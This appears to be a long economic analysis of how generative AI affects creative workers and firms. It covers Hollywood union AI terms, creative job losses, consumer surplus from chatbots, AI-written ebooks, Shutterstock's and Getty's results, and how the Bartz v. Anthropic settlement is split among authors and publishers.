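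Effects artists may have lost less than Netflix saved. Sarandos said some productions would have had to cut back important sequences without AI. Suppose a battle scene costs $2 million by the usual methods and $1 million with AI. If the director would have left it out at $2 million, no one loses work and the people who make the AI version gain some. If the director would have included it anyway, effects workers lose up to $2 million, less whatever they earn from the AI version.

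Reinvested savings may also go to people already doing well. If every streaming service spends its savings bidding for the same stars and sports leagues, the stars and leagues get much of the money. Live programs account for just over 5 percent of Netflix's content spending in 2026 but about 1 percent of viewing.

Advertisers can also lose their savings to the channels that sell airtime. Suppose an advertiser has a budget of $100,000, of which $30,000 pays for making a commercial and $70,000 for showing it. If AI cuts the cost of making it to $10,000 and the advertiser spends the savings on airtime, $20,000 moves from the film crew to the channels. If all advertisers do this, the price of airtime rises and many of them get little for the extra money. Netflix expects its advertising revenue to roughly double to $3 billion in 2026 and partly credits its AI tools for advertisers.

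### What the Hollywood unions won

AI was a major issue in the 2023 strikes by Hollywood writers and actors. In 2026, the unions for writers, actors and directors each agreed to new four-year contracts with the studios, and all three include terms on AI.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, focused on what the contract calls synthetics, AI-generated characters that look like real people but don't resemble any particular actor. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the terms. Studios state that they do not intend to give a human role to a synthetic unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with a digital replica of a real actor. They must notify the union and bargain. If a studio breaks these terms, the union can seek damages greater than a human actor would have earned.

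If damages are too low, a studio could profit from breaking the rule. Suppose an actor would cost $20,000, a synthetic costs $2,000, and the union wins half the cases it brings. If damages only matched the actor's pay, a studio using the synthetic would expect to spend $12,000, which is cheaper than hiring the actor. If damages were $60,000, it would expect to spend $32,000. According to RedShark News (2026), the union's leaders argue that the terms will limit synthetics to a few unusual cases. Whether they do depends on what arbitrators accept as significant value and how much they award.

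The contract also sets minimum pay when a studio uses a replica it did not create, such as one the actor already owns. The studio must now pay at least a performer's daily minimum, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them. Previously the actor had to negotiate a fee. For films and shows that start shooting in or after July 2027, studios will also need the actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica.

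According to SAG-AFTRA, its 2025 commercials contract requires advertisers to pay one and a half times the normal session fee for a performance generated from an actor's replica. The contract is also meant to remove any cost advantage of synthetic performers. A replica can still be cheaper for the advertiser. If the session fee is $800, the advertiser pays the actor $1,200 but may avoid a day of filming that costs $20,000. The actor earns $400 more than the normal fee, but the camera crew loses a day's work.

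The writers won less. The Writers Guild of America (WGA, 2026) kept its 2023 protections, and studios must now notify it when they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system that produces new material. The guild can ask to discuss payment, but the contract guarantees none. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* calls the contract summary fairly light on AI. Actors have a similar right to notice and discussion, and so do directors, according to the Miami Herald's *DGA's board backs tentative contract with major studios*. The Directors Guild of America (DGA, 2026) also secured directors' control over AI-generated footage, a renewed promise that a person will do directors' work, and an employer-funded training program.

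These contracts don't cover most of the people whose work AI is changing at Netflix. They protect writers, actors and directors, but productions have used AI most heavily in post-production. Netflix names three titles as examples of complex AI sequences. One is Indian and one is Brazilian, and contracts with US unions have little force in those countries.

Minimum pay rises each year under all three contracts, mostly by 3 percent, so studios can't respond to AI by cutting the lowest rates. Any drop in demand would therefore mean fewer jobs, as in the earlier case where the price couldn't fall.

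### Jobs in film, publishing and the arts

US creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, according to *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026). Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of their total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. Politano finds losses of similar depth and length only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

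He also names causes other than AI. Hollywood companies have merged, studios have moved production abroad, and audiences have switched from television and films to social media. Newspapers and magazines have been cutting jobs for decades. Media companies say little about their use of AI, partly to avoid a public backlash and partly because AI-made work may not qualify for copyright. This makes it hard to separate AI's effect from that of the other causes.

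Politano's best evidence for AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing, but other factors could explain part of that difference. Theaters and concert halls closed during the pandemic, so some of their growth since 2022 is probably recovery, and social media competes with television far more than with concerts.

The timing of the job losses isn't clear evidence that AI caused them either. Creative industries lost about 50,000 jobs a year throughout the period, although the losses have sped up in recent months. Film studios had little use for AI video tools in 2022 but routinely used them in production by 2026, so the losses should have grown much more if these tools were the main cause. Older causes may have faded as AI's effect grew, leaving the total about the same.

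In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis (2026) compared artistic occupations with each other from 2017 to 2024. He ranked them by the share of their tasks that a language model could plausibly do or help with. He gives some of the scores in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*: 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers. He then used a difference-in-differences analysis to test whether the more exposed occupations did worse after ChatGPT came out.

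In *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Makridis finds that the earnings of artists more exposed to generative AI did not fall noticeably compared with those of less exposed artists. Most of the estimates are close to zero or slightly positive. In some versions of the analysis, however, exposed occupations had weaker job growth in 2023. Makridis acknowledges that the margins of error are large and that the data cover only the early period. His results rule out a collapse in pay across the exposed occupations by 2024, but not a moderate loss.

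The clearest change was in hours, which rose in the more exposed occupations from 2022 and stayed higher through 2024, according to Makridis's analysis of Census Bureau data that include self-employed artists. He suggests in an article for the Association for Cultural Economics International that artists may be trying more ideas and revising more without earning more for it. If a composer works 5 percent more hours for the same annual income, her hourly pay falls by nearly 5 percent, a loss that wouldn't appear in a comparison of annual earnings. AI can't be the whole explanation, though, because hours began rising in 2022 and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year.

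Politano's and Makridis's findings can both be right. Politano counts everyone employed in an industry, including accountants and drivers, but leaves out an illustrator who works for a bank. Makridis compares one kind of artist with another. When a studio cancels a film, an animator and an actor may both lose their jobs. That lowers Politano's count by two but doesn't change Makridis's comparison if both occupations shrink at the same rate. A general decline in Hollywood would produce this pattern even without AI. So would AI-made videos that draw viewers away from films, because the actor would lose work even though AI can do few of her tasks.

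## What consumers and AI companies gain

Studios and card companies may keep most of what AI saves them, but people who use chatbots benefit directly, often for free. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimate this benefit at about $172 billion a year in the United States by early 2026. That figure covers every use of a chatbot, from recipes to computer code, so the total alone doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from creative work.

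### What people want in return for giving up chatbots

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so economists can't infer their value from what people spend. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead asked 1,908 US users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one of seven sums between $1 and $500, picked at random. The share of people who refuse each sum traces out a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value of access.

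Users would want $124.50 on average, but half would accept $11.40 or less. The mean is so much higher than the median because a few people value chatbots far more than most users do. For example, if ten users wanted $0, $1, $2, $5, $10, $13, $50, $150, $500 and $500, the mean would be $123 and the median $11.50, with the last two users accounting for four-fifths of the total.

In the survey, 12 percent refused even $500. The researchers capped each person's value at $500, but these users contribute about $60 to the mean, almost half of it. If they would also have refused $1,000, the mean would be at least $184. If they would really have taken $50, it would be about $70. The offers were hypothetical, so they lost nothing by exaggerating.

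Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated the total by multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months. The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025, when there were fewer users and the mean was $98 a month. The mean is the right figure for a total, but a typical user's gain is closer to the median, about $137 a year.

Subtracting creators' losses from the $172 billion would be wrong. Of the users surveyed, 83 percent sought information from AI, 54 percent used it for writing and 36 percent for images or other media. People who used AI for information or technical help valued it more than similar people who didn't, but there was no detectable difference for writing or media. This suggests that creative uses account for a modest part of the total. Still, each 1 percent of the total is $1.7 billion, and nobody has measured the share that comes from work people would otherwise have bought.

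The estimate also overlaps with clients' savings, because nearly half of the users surveyed use AI for work. The owner of the greeting-card company, for example, might ask for $75 more in a month when she needs a picture. Adding her answer to her company's savings would count that $75 twice. The users surveyed are also all American, while most of the freelancers that Liu and colleagues studied live in developing countries.

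### Three times as many books

Researchers can measure AI's contribution to creative work more directly in the book market. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) counted new English-language ebooks on Amazon. Releases held steady at about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 a month in late 2025. The researchers also ran the first 1,000 words of 48,193 randomly chosen books through Pangram, an AI-text detector. The share in which it detected AI text rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than 60 percent during 2025.

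These books were less popular. Reimers and Waldfogel measured popularity by how many readers rated a book, which closely tracks sales. Books with AI text drew 61 percent fewer ratings than human-written books of the same category and release date. Most of the gap arose because less successful authors were more likely to use AI. Among books by the same author, the gap was 35 to 40 percent as large, and it narrowed each year.

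Some of the extra books were still worth having. In each category and month, new books ranked below the 200 most popular were better than before, though the top 200 were not. A reader who gets through the best mysteries quickly now has a better selection to turn to next.

To put a value on this, Reimers and Waldfogel compared readers' surplus from all new books with their surplus from only the books without AI text. The AI books added 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. When new books are a small part of what people could be doing with their time and money, their model comes down to approximately this:

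Gain = 1 / (1 − a)^(1 − σ) − 1

Here a is the AI books' share of all use of new books, and σ measures how readily readers swap one new book for another. If σ is 1, new books are interchangeable, so AI books only take readers from other authors and readers gain nothing. Reimers and Waldfogel set σ at 0.443, an estimate from their earlier work. A gain of 7.2 percent then implies that AI books made up nearly 12 percent of new-book use in 2025. At that share, the gain would be 3.2 percent if σ were 0.75 and 9.8 percent if it were 0.25.

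In the first version of their paper, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel calculated that AI could eventually raise readers' surplus by a quarter to a half, but in a later revision, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they call the increase modest.

The calculation assumes that authors would have written the same human-written books without AI. The evidence for books supports this, since the number and popularity of human-written books stayed stable and authors active before 2023 released more books than before. But human output fell on the stock-image platform and on Pixiv. If AI discourages human authors later, readers will gain less than calculated.

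### Finding a good book

Extra books of middling quality are a modest gain if readers can easily ignore the bad ones, according to *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post about Reimers and Waldfogel's study. The study's model does not count the time readers spend choosing. Suppose a reader buys 20 new novels a year and gets $2.50 of surplus from each, or $50 in all. A 7.2 percent increase in that surplus is worth $3.60 to her. If she values her time at $10 an hour, just over one extra minute of searching per novel cancels the gain.

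Consumers in other markets already lose a lot by choosing badly. *Information and the Welfare Benefits from Differentiated Products*, by Reimers, Riedl and Waldfogel, uses data on which video games people bought, how long they played them and whether they regretted the purchase. It estimates that perfect information could raise players' surplus by more than their current spending on games.

Amazon requires authors to tell it when AI generated a book's text, but it doesn't tell readers. Star ratings help readers avoid AI books, which get lower ones, but a new book has none. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon from January 2023 to March 2026. None disclosed whether it contained AI text. Novels with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI made up 20 percent of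 titles but 12 percent of sales. Rankings are becoming less useful for avoiding such novels, because by 2026 they were 31 percent of the new arrivals among the 25 best-ranked titles in each genre of the sample.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew only 9-fold. These figures overstate the fall in revenue per title because the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so every title was new in the first quarter and most were past their launch by the last. Comparing each book's pre-orders and first 90 days of sales is more reliable. By that measure, revenue per selling title fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight among books without AI text.

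The exception was fantasy and horror, which AI reached last. Revenue per human-written title rose by 35 percent there, so a general slump in fiction can't easily explain the falls in other genres. Genres differ in many other ways, though, and the researchers describe the link between AI and revenue as an association. Reimers and Waldfogel found no fall in the popularity of human-written books, but they measured ratings in all categories, not revenue in genre fiction. Both findings could be right if authors are charging less, in which case readers gain some of what authors lose.

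### Fewer and more uniform human works

People who enjoy human-made work could lose in the long run if its makers stop sharing it. In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied this on Unsplash, a site where photographers post pictures that anyone can use for free. In August 2020 Unsplash released 25,000 nature photographs for uses that included training commercial AI. Photographers whose pictures were released received no payment and could not opt out. Unsplash took the pictures from a larger pool of suitable ones in an essentially arbitrary order, so photographers with pictures in the pool but not in the release form a natural comparison group.

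Photographers with pictures in the release had been uploading about 2.9 pictures a month, and this fell by 1.1, or 38 percent, relative to the comparison group. The drop was 22 percent for those with one picture in the release and 45 percent for those with several. The overall drop grew from about 35 to 49 percent after August 2022, when good image generators became widely available. Photographers who advertised themselves as available for hire uploaded 1.6 fewer pictures a month, compared with 0.7 fewer for the others.

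One weakness is that photographers in the release had been uploading more than twice as many pictures as the comparison group. If both groups had lost interest and halved their uploads, the gap between them would have shrunk by about one picture a month, which is nearly the whole estimated effect. But both groups' uploads had been steady for 18 months before the release, and the drop came right after it. Peukert and colleagues also report broadly similar results from a method that compares percentage changes, although that method is sensitive to the most prolific photographers.

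The photographers don't seem to have given up photography. The researchers found no matching change in the Instagram posts of 1,084 people who listed an account. Photographers in the release were also three times as likely as the comparison group to have joined Unsplash+, a program that pays contributors and forbids AI training on their pictures. The public may therefore have lost free access to some pictures that still exist.

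Peukert and colleagues calculate that opening the whole catalog to commercial AI would have cut the flow of new pictures by 39 percent. This assumes that every photographer would react like those in the release, whose pictures Unsplash's editors had chosen as especially good. The effect on variety was much smaller. *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from the Spanish business school Esade, gives newer estimates that the variety of new images fell by about 4 percent over three years and repetition rose by 2.5 percent.

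Best-selling AI novels also reuse more existing language than best-selling novels without AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues searched for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. These phrases made up 45 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning AI-heavy books, 38 percent in the top 50 without AI text, and 19 percent in 200 novels that had won or been nominated for literary awards. Self-published genre fiction was therefore formulaic even without AI, and its readers may like it that way. Among the best-selling AI books, those with more of these phrases earned more.

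### What AI companies collect

AI companies earn much less from generative AI than users gain from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion estimate with about $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025 for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson put users' surplus for 2024 at $97 billion and the companies' US revenue from generative AI at about $7 billion. In both comparisons, the companies collect 7 or 8 percent of the combined total. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept about 3 percent of the social gains from major technologies in the late twentieth century.

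The $14.2 billion figure comes from a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner, which is old for a market growing this fast. The figure is also meant to exclude business customers, such as the companies in Ramp's records.

Revenue also overstates what the companies gain. Even the AI company's $4 gain on the greeting-card picture left out the cost of building the model. If that cost came to $7 per picture, the company would lose $3 on each one and its investors would make up the difference.

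Whether investors are subsidizing users depends on why an AI company is losing money. If its revenue covers the cost of running its current model and the loss comes from training the next one, investors are funding a future product. If its revenue doesn't cover running costs, investors are subsidizing current users. Suppose a company has 100 users, 25 of whom pay $20 a month, and each user costs $6 a month to serve. It takes in $500 and spends $600, so investors cover an average of $1 per user each month. A single figure for a company's operating loss doesn't show which case applies.

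If a subsidy ended and every user had to pay $20 a month, nobody would lose more than $20, so users would on average keep at least $104 of the $124.50. But half of users would give up their chatbot for $11.40, so at least half would probably leave.

Investors who accept losses now expect profits later, either because costs will fall or because prices will rise. No single company could charge close to $124.50 today, because that is the value of all AI tools together. The average user in the survey used 2.6 tools, and people who used several didn't value AI access more than people who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as a hint that users can easily substitute one tool for another.

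### If a few suppliers raise prices

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that buys AI from a foreign supplier with the power to set the price. The greeting-card example illustrates their argument. The card company got $30 of surplus from hiring the illustrator, so it would pay up to $80 for an AI picture worth $110 to it before going back to her.

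The illustrator can lower that limit by cutting her price. At $71, she still receives the $60 she needs after the marketplace takes its 15 percent. Hiring her would then give the card company $59 of surplus, so it would pay at most $51 for the AI picture.

| Change from before AI | AI picture costs $5 | AI picture costs $51 | AI picture costs $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | −$25 | −$25 | −$25 |
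| Marketplace | −$15 | −$15 | −$15 |
| Card company | +$75 | +$29 | $0 |
| AI company | +$4 | +$50 | +$79 |
| Total | +$39 | +$39 | +$39 |
| Total without the AI company | +$35 | −$11 | −$40 |

The higher AI price takes away the card company's gain without helping the illustrator. In simpler models, firms rehire workers when machines are expensive. But in Athey and Scott Morton's model, firms either adopt AI or they don't, and a powerful supplier usually charges as much as it can without losing them. Displaced workers can then face both lower wages when AI arrives and higher prices for the things they buy when AI's price rises.

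The last row of the table applies to a country whose AI company is abroad, or whose AI profits reach few of its people. Such a country is $35 better off per picture with cheap AI, but worse off with expensive AI than with none.

Higher AI prices also reduce variety. The card for retiring beekeepers, which brings in $60 after printing, is worth making with a $51 picture but not with an $80 one. A fixed fee for access to AI reduces the number of firms. If the card industry earns $1 million a year above its printing costs and each firm needs $10,000 to cover its overheads, there is room for 100 firms. An access fee of $2,500 reduces that to 80. A fee for each use raises the cost of every item sold, which pushes up prices. Athey and Scott Morton warn that if a government caps only one of these fees, the supplier may raise the other.

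Athey and Scott Morton call their models deliberately stylized. The most important simplification is the assumption of a single supplier. Competition between AI companies keeps prices down even when clients don't want to go back to human work. They also point to open models, which anyone can download and run. If the card company could make an equally good picture on its own computer for $1, no supplier could charge it $51.

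## Do the losses fall on corporations?

People who play down the harm to artists often say that generative AI mostly takes business from large companies, such as stock-image agencies, film studios and publishers. Others say that people who make pictures with AI would never have hired an artist, or that copyright income goes to companies, so protecting it would do little for artists. The first claim is about who loses a sale, the second about whether anyone loses one, and the third about who would collect any compensation.

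### What each claim implies

The claim that the losses fall on corporations fits stock images much better than commissioned work. When a buyer stops spending $100 on the stock-image platform that Goldberg and Lam studied, the platform loses $67 and artists lose $33. When a client stops spending $100 on freelance work, the marketplace loses about $20 if it is Upwork or about $28 if it is Fiverr, and freelancers lose the rest.

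Mark MacCarthy, a writer on technology policy, makes a version of the argument about casual users in a Brookings article. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on a pirated copy of his book, but he says this did not harm the book's market, because nobody would go to Llama 3 instead of buying the book. If he is right, neither he nor his publisher lost a sale, so there was no loss for a corporation to bear. The argument is weaker for a whole market than for one book, because human artists can lose many sales even when most AI pictures replace nothing, as happened on the stock-image platform.

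The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, the best-known critic of copyright as a remedy, argues in *Rewriting copyright law to combat AI won't protect creators* that a law requiring permission to train AI would not get creative workers paid or protect their jobs. Large companies already control the copyrights to huge amounts of training data, and he says they are licensing it to pay workers less. He thinks artists have a lot to lose and that the compensation would go to their employers, though people sometimes cite him as if he thought artists had little to lose.

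### Shutterstock's results

Shutterstock, one of the largest stock-image companies, has lost revenue quickly. The 2026 figures here come from secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), which summarizes the company's filing. Most of the 2025 figures are calculated from the percentage changes.

| Shutterstock, July to September | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
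| Content revenue | $195m | $158m | −19% |
| Data, distribution and services | $66m | $16m | −76% |
| Paid downloads | 111.7m | 90.9m | −19% |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $79m | $42m | −47% |

Shutterstock's content revenue per download was about $1.74 in both years. Buyers left and the price stayed the same, as in the earlier fixed-price example. If Shutterstock paid contributors 33 percent, as the platform Goldberg and Lam studied does, contributors would have borne about $12 million of the $37 million fall in content revenue.

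Shutterstock's owners bore a good part of the loss. Total revenue fell by about $86 million and adjusted EBITDA by about $37 million, so costs must have fallen by about $49 million. On that measure, owners absorbed a little over two-fifths of the lost revenue, and contributors, staff and other suppliers absorbed the rest. The company also suspended its dividend in July, and its shares fell 24.9 percent that day, according to StockStory's *Why Shutterstock (SSTK) Shares Are Plunging Today* (2026).

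The reported net loss of $197.8 million makes the quarter look worse than it was, because it includes a $203.3 million write-down of goodwill. Goodwill is the amount a company paid for past acquisitions beyond the value of their other assets. The company wrote it down because those businesses now look less valuable, and the write-down used no cash.

More than half of the fall in Shutterstock's revenue came from data, distribution and services, the segment that includes sales of training data to AI developers. The AI industry also competes with Shutterstock, and income from it can disappear quickly. AI may not have caused the whole fall in downloads. Some customers may have moved to rivals, including stock libraries that sell AI-generated pictures, in which case other companies gained much of what Shutterstock lost.

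### Getty's bankruptcy

Getty Images, Shutterstock's main rival, filed for bankruptcy on October 21, 2026. Its plan would cancel all 421 million of its shares and give ownership to the Getty family and the investment firm Koch Equity Development. A court hearing on the plan is set for December 14 (Rijo, 2026, *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt*). Holders of $270 million in unsecured notes would get back about 63 percent. Getty told its photographers that their royalty rates would not change (Schrader, 2026, *Getty Images files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware*). In this case, shareholders and lenders bear the losses first.

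But AI seems to have caused only a small part of those losses. Getty blamed court judgments of more than $200 million, its failed $3.7 billion merger with Shutterstock, and debt payments of about $239 million a year. It said the trends affecting iStock, its cheaper library, and its advertising-agency customers "are manageable and would not alone have necessitated" bankruptcy.

StockStory's *Getty Images (NYSE:GETY) Misses Q2 CY2026 Revenue Estimates, Stock Drops 15.2%* (2026) gives Getty's operating margin for the second quarter as 14.1 percent, down from 15.1 percent a year earlier. On revenue of $229.1 million, that means operating profit fell by only about $3 million. Interest costs rose by almost $21 million.

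Stout, in *Getty Images Chapter 11*, also blames debt more than AI, though he says AI has hurt iStock and other businesses that rely on generic pictures, such as one of an office meeting. Revenue is up for news, sports and celebrity photographs, which clients can't replace with generated images because they need a record of what actually happened.

Debt also makes a company's share price a poor measure of how much business it has lost. Suppose a company's business is worth $1,000 and it owes lenders $900, so its shares are worth $100. If AI reduces the value of the business by 10 percent, the shares are worth nothing. If the company had no debt, its shares would lose 10 percent of their value.

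### What a falling share price measures

A share price also depends on expected future profits. If investors expect a company to earn $10 a share every year and want a 10 percent return, they will pay $100 a share. If they come to expect earnings of $6 a year because of AI, the price falls to $60. Whoever holds the shares that day loses $40 a share, before the company has lost any profit. Somebody who then buys at $60 still earns 10 percent if profits fall to $6 a share, so they bear none of the loss.

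Current shareholders therefore bear the whole expected loss at once, while a freelancer bears hers month by month as clients leave. Adding the lower profits that follow to the fall in the share price would count the same loss twice. If the expected damage never comes, the price recovers, and the gain goes to whoever holds the shares at that point.

The advertising group WPP has lost most of its market value, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall AI caused. *'End of an era' as advertising firm WPP drops out* (Sweney, 2025) reports that its value dropped from about £24 billion in 2017 to £3.1 billion in December 2025. The shares lost about two-thirds of their value in 2025 alone. But WPP had also lost big accounts, including Coca-Cola's media business in North America and Mars's worldwide, according to Campaign Asia's *WPP stock plunges 16% to lowest level since 1998* (2025).

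Comparing WPP's share price with a rival's gives a rough check on how much of its fall was due to investors' fears about AI. interactive investor's *WPP unveils return-to-growth plan* reports that WPP's shares more than halved in 2025, while those of Publicis, a French advertising group, fell by just over a tenth. Fears about AI presumably affected both companies. If Publicis's fall reflects the effect of those fears, most of WPP's fall had other causes. The comparison fails if WPP is more exposed to AI than Publicis. Sweney reports that WPP was struggling to match rivals' AI and data capabilities, which could explain some of the lost accounts. Even then, money moved from WPP's shareholders to its rivals' shareholders, and the industry as a whole lost less than WPP did.

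By October 2026 WPP's shares had risen 14 percent for the year, according to Reuters' *WPP says turnaround on track as third-quarter revenue decline narrows* (2026). Third-quarter revenue, excluding the bills WPP pays on clients' behalf, was 2.1 percent lower than a year earlier. Koopman's *WPP sales return to growth as Cindy Rose's turnaround gathers pace* (2026) reports that revenue from creative work fell 5.1 percent, while revenue from production, the making of the advertisements, rose 2.5 percent. Production is the work that image and video generators do most directly. WPP may be keeping that work by using the tools itself. If so, the camera crews and illustrators it used to hire could be losing work while its production revenue grows.

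### What companies can do that freelancers can't

Companies can cut costs when revenue falls. WPP plans to cut about £500 million from its annual costs by 2028, and Shutterstock has cut operating expenses by 30 percent. Upwork and the translation agency RWS also protected their profits by spending less. Each cut reduces someone's income, often a freelancer's or an employee's. A freelancer who loses a client has few suppliers she can pay less, so she can cut little besides her own living costs.

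Companies also have more than one source of revenue. Getty's sales to large business customers grew while iStock shrank, and about 44 percent of its revenue comes from outside the United States. Investors can spread the risk further. Suppose a saver has $100,000 in a fund that holds 0.1 percent of its money in stock-image and advertising companies. If those shares lose two-thirds of their value, she loses about $67, and the fund probably owns shares in companies that gain from AI. An illustrator who earns $40,000 and loses 30 percent of her work loses $12,000 a year, and she can't spread that risk across other people's careers.

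A company with a large catalog can license it. Getty has signed deals to display its pictures in ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and it earns revenue from customers who train models on its library. The library holds more than 662 million pictures and videos, and Getty works with more than 600,000 creators. Much of the catalog is not Getty's own. In the *Joint Case Management Statement and Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a court filing by Getty Images and Stability AI, Getty says hundreds of thousands of photographers rely on the licensing income it generates for them.

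Finally, companies can sue. Getty is suing Stability AI in California over about 12 million images that it says Stability copied to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In a parallel British case, a judge ruled in November 2025 that some of Stable Diffusion's outputs infringed Getty's trademarks. Getty Images (2025) called the ruling a significant win, but Getty had abandoned part of its case during the trial, according to the law firm Milbank's *A win for AI developers?*. Suing is expensive and uncertain even for a large company. A freelancer who owns a copyright can join a class action, but nobody can sue a client for generating a picture instead of commissioning one.

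### Dividing the Anthropic settlement

The largest payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors against an AI company that had downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies of books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on the books was fair use, a legal exception that permits some copying without permission, but he left the claims about the pirated copies for a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The payment is therefore for piracy rather than training, and a company that bought the books could owe nothing under the same ruling. The settlement also gives Anthropic no permission for future uses, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top 5 Things You Need to Know*.

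Another judge approved the settlement in July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from a blog that warns authors about bad deals and scams, sets out the figures. Lawyers' fees, expenses, administration and small awards to the lead plaintiffs come to about $122 million. The remaining $1.378 billion covers 440,490 books for which somebody filed a claim, or about $3,127 each. What a writer receives depends on who owns the copyright:

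| Kind of book | Writer | Publisher or other owner |
|---|---|---|
| Trade book still under contract, default split | $1,564 | $1,564 |
| Self-published, or rights returned to the author | $3,127 | $0 |
| Work made for hire, owned by the client | $0 | $3,127 |
| Copyright not registered in time | $0 | $0 |

Publishers share in the settlement because the judge defined the class as all "beneficial or legal copyright owners." Educational books have no default split, so the contract decides. Bloomsbury, a British publisher, has 14,087 titles in the settlement, and Writer Beware estimates the publisher's half at about $21 million. An author with three titles under contract would get about $4,700. Bloomsbury's authors together get as much as Bloomsbury does, but each is paid only for their own books.

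This is better for authors than Doctorow's argument would predict, since half is a much larger share than most authors receive from sales. But the circumstances were unusual. Authors brought the lawsuit, and Alsup delayed his approval because he worried that lawyers would force a behind-the-scenes deal on authors. The lawyers then returned with a plan for dividing the money. When a publisher sells a license directly to an AI company, no judge reviews the authors' share.

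The settlement excludes most of what Anthropic downloaded. The list of eligible books has 482,460 titles, about 7 percent of the number of pirated copies, although some of those copies were duplicates. Books without a timely US copyright registration don't qualify, even when the publisher had promised to register them. Macmillan has said it will pay authors what they lost through its mistakes, and Writer Beware knows of no other publisher that has promised this (*Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026). The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, says authors in this position may have a breach-of-contract claim against their publishers.

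Settlement payments have begun. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* says the first installment, $2,203.56 per book, was due in the week of November 23, 2026. The rest will follow after Anthropic pays the remaining money into the settlement fund.

### Work that the client owns

The freelancers who account for most of the lost work measured so far will get little or nothing from such settlements. Under US law, an employer owns what its employees create at work. A client can also own a commissioned work from the start if the parties sign an agreement and the work falls into one of nine categories, which include translations and illustrations for books. For other work, the client can buy the copyright. Upwork's standard terms give the client ownership after payment, unless the two sides agree otherwise.

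Copyright payments go to the owners of existing work, who may not be the people losing work to AI. Suppose a copywriter has sold 300 product descriptions to shops, and an AI company pays the copyright owners $10 for each one. The shops collect $3,000 and also save money by generating new descriptions with AI. The copywriter loses the work and gets none of the payment. A novelist whose sales have not fallen, meanwhile, could get $1,564 for one book.

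Stock photographers usually keep their copyrights and license their work to the agency, so they can share in the payments. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) describes Shutterstock's Contributor Fund as dividing a percentage of data-licensing revenue among contributors in proportion to the amount of work each contributed. If sales of data to AI developers account for much of the 76 percent fall in Shutterstock's data segment, payments from the fund should have fallen sharply too.

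Doctorow's argument applies most clearly to future contracts. Suppose a new law gives authors a $600 license fee for every book an AI company trains on, and a publisher was about to offer an author a $5,000 advance. If no other publisher wants her book, the publisher can offer $4,400 and keep the $600 gain for itself. If several publishers want it, competition prevents this. Competition would help her even if the law gave the $600 to the publisher, because rivals would bid the advance up towards $5,600.

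Taxation has the same distinction, between statutory and economic incidence. Under existing contracts, the money mostly stays with whoever the law gives it to, because the terms are fixed. In new contracts, bargaining power matters more than the law. Doctorow thinks creators have little bargaining power because a handful of publishers, studios and record labels dominate their industries. In Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that he advises, repeats his comparison of giving artists more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money for the bully to take. As evidence, it cites the multimillion-dollar licenses that music companies sold in the late 2000s and early 2010s, which it says did little for musicians.

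### Market dilution

MacCarthy argued that Llama doesn't replace his book. Authors' lawyers answer that a model can harm an author by filling the market with similar books, even if it reproduces none of her sentences. They call this market dilution. It matters legally because US courts weigh four factors in fair-use cases, including the effect of the copying on the market for the original work.

In May 2025 the US Copyright Office accepted the argument in principle in a draft report. It said the speed and scale of AI output created a serious risk of diluting the markets for works like those in the training data, but acknowledged that courts had not settled the question. The following month, two federal judges in California disagreed about the argument in rulings issued within two days of each other. Judge Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write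 well would lead to more competing books. In his view, copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

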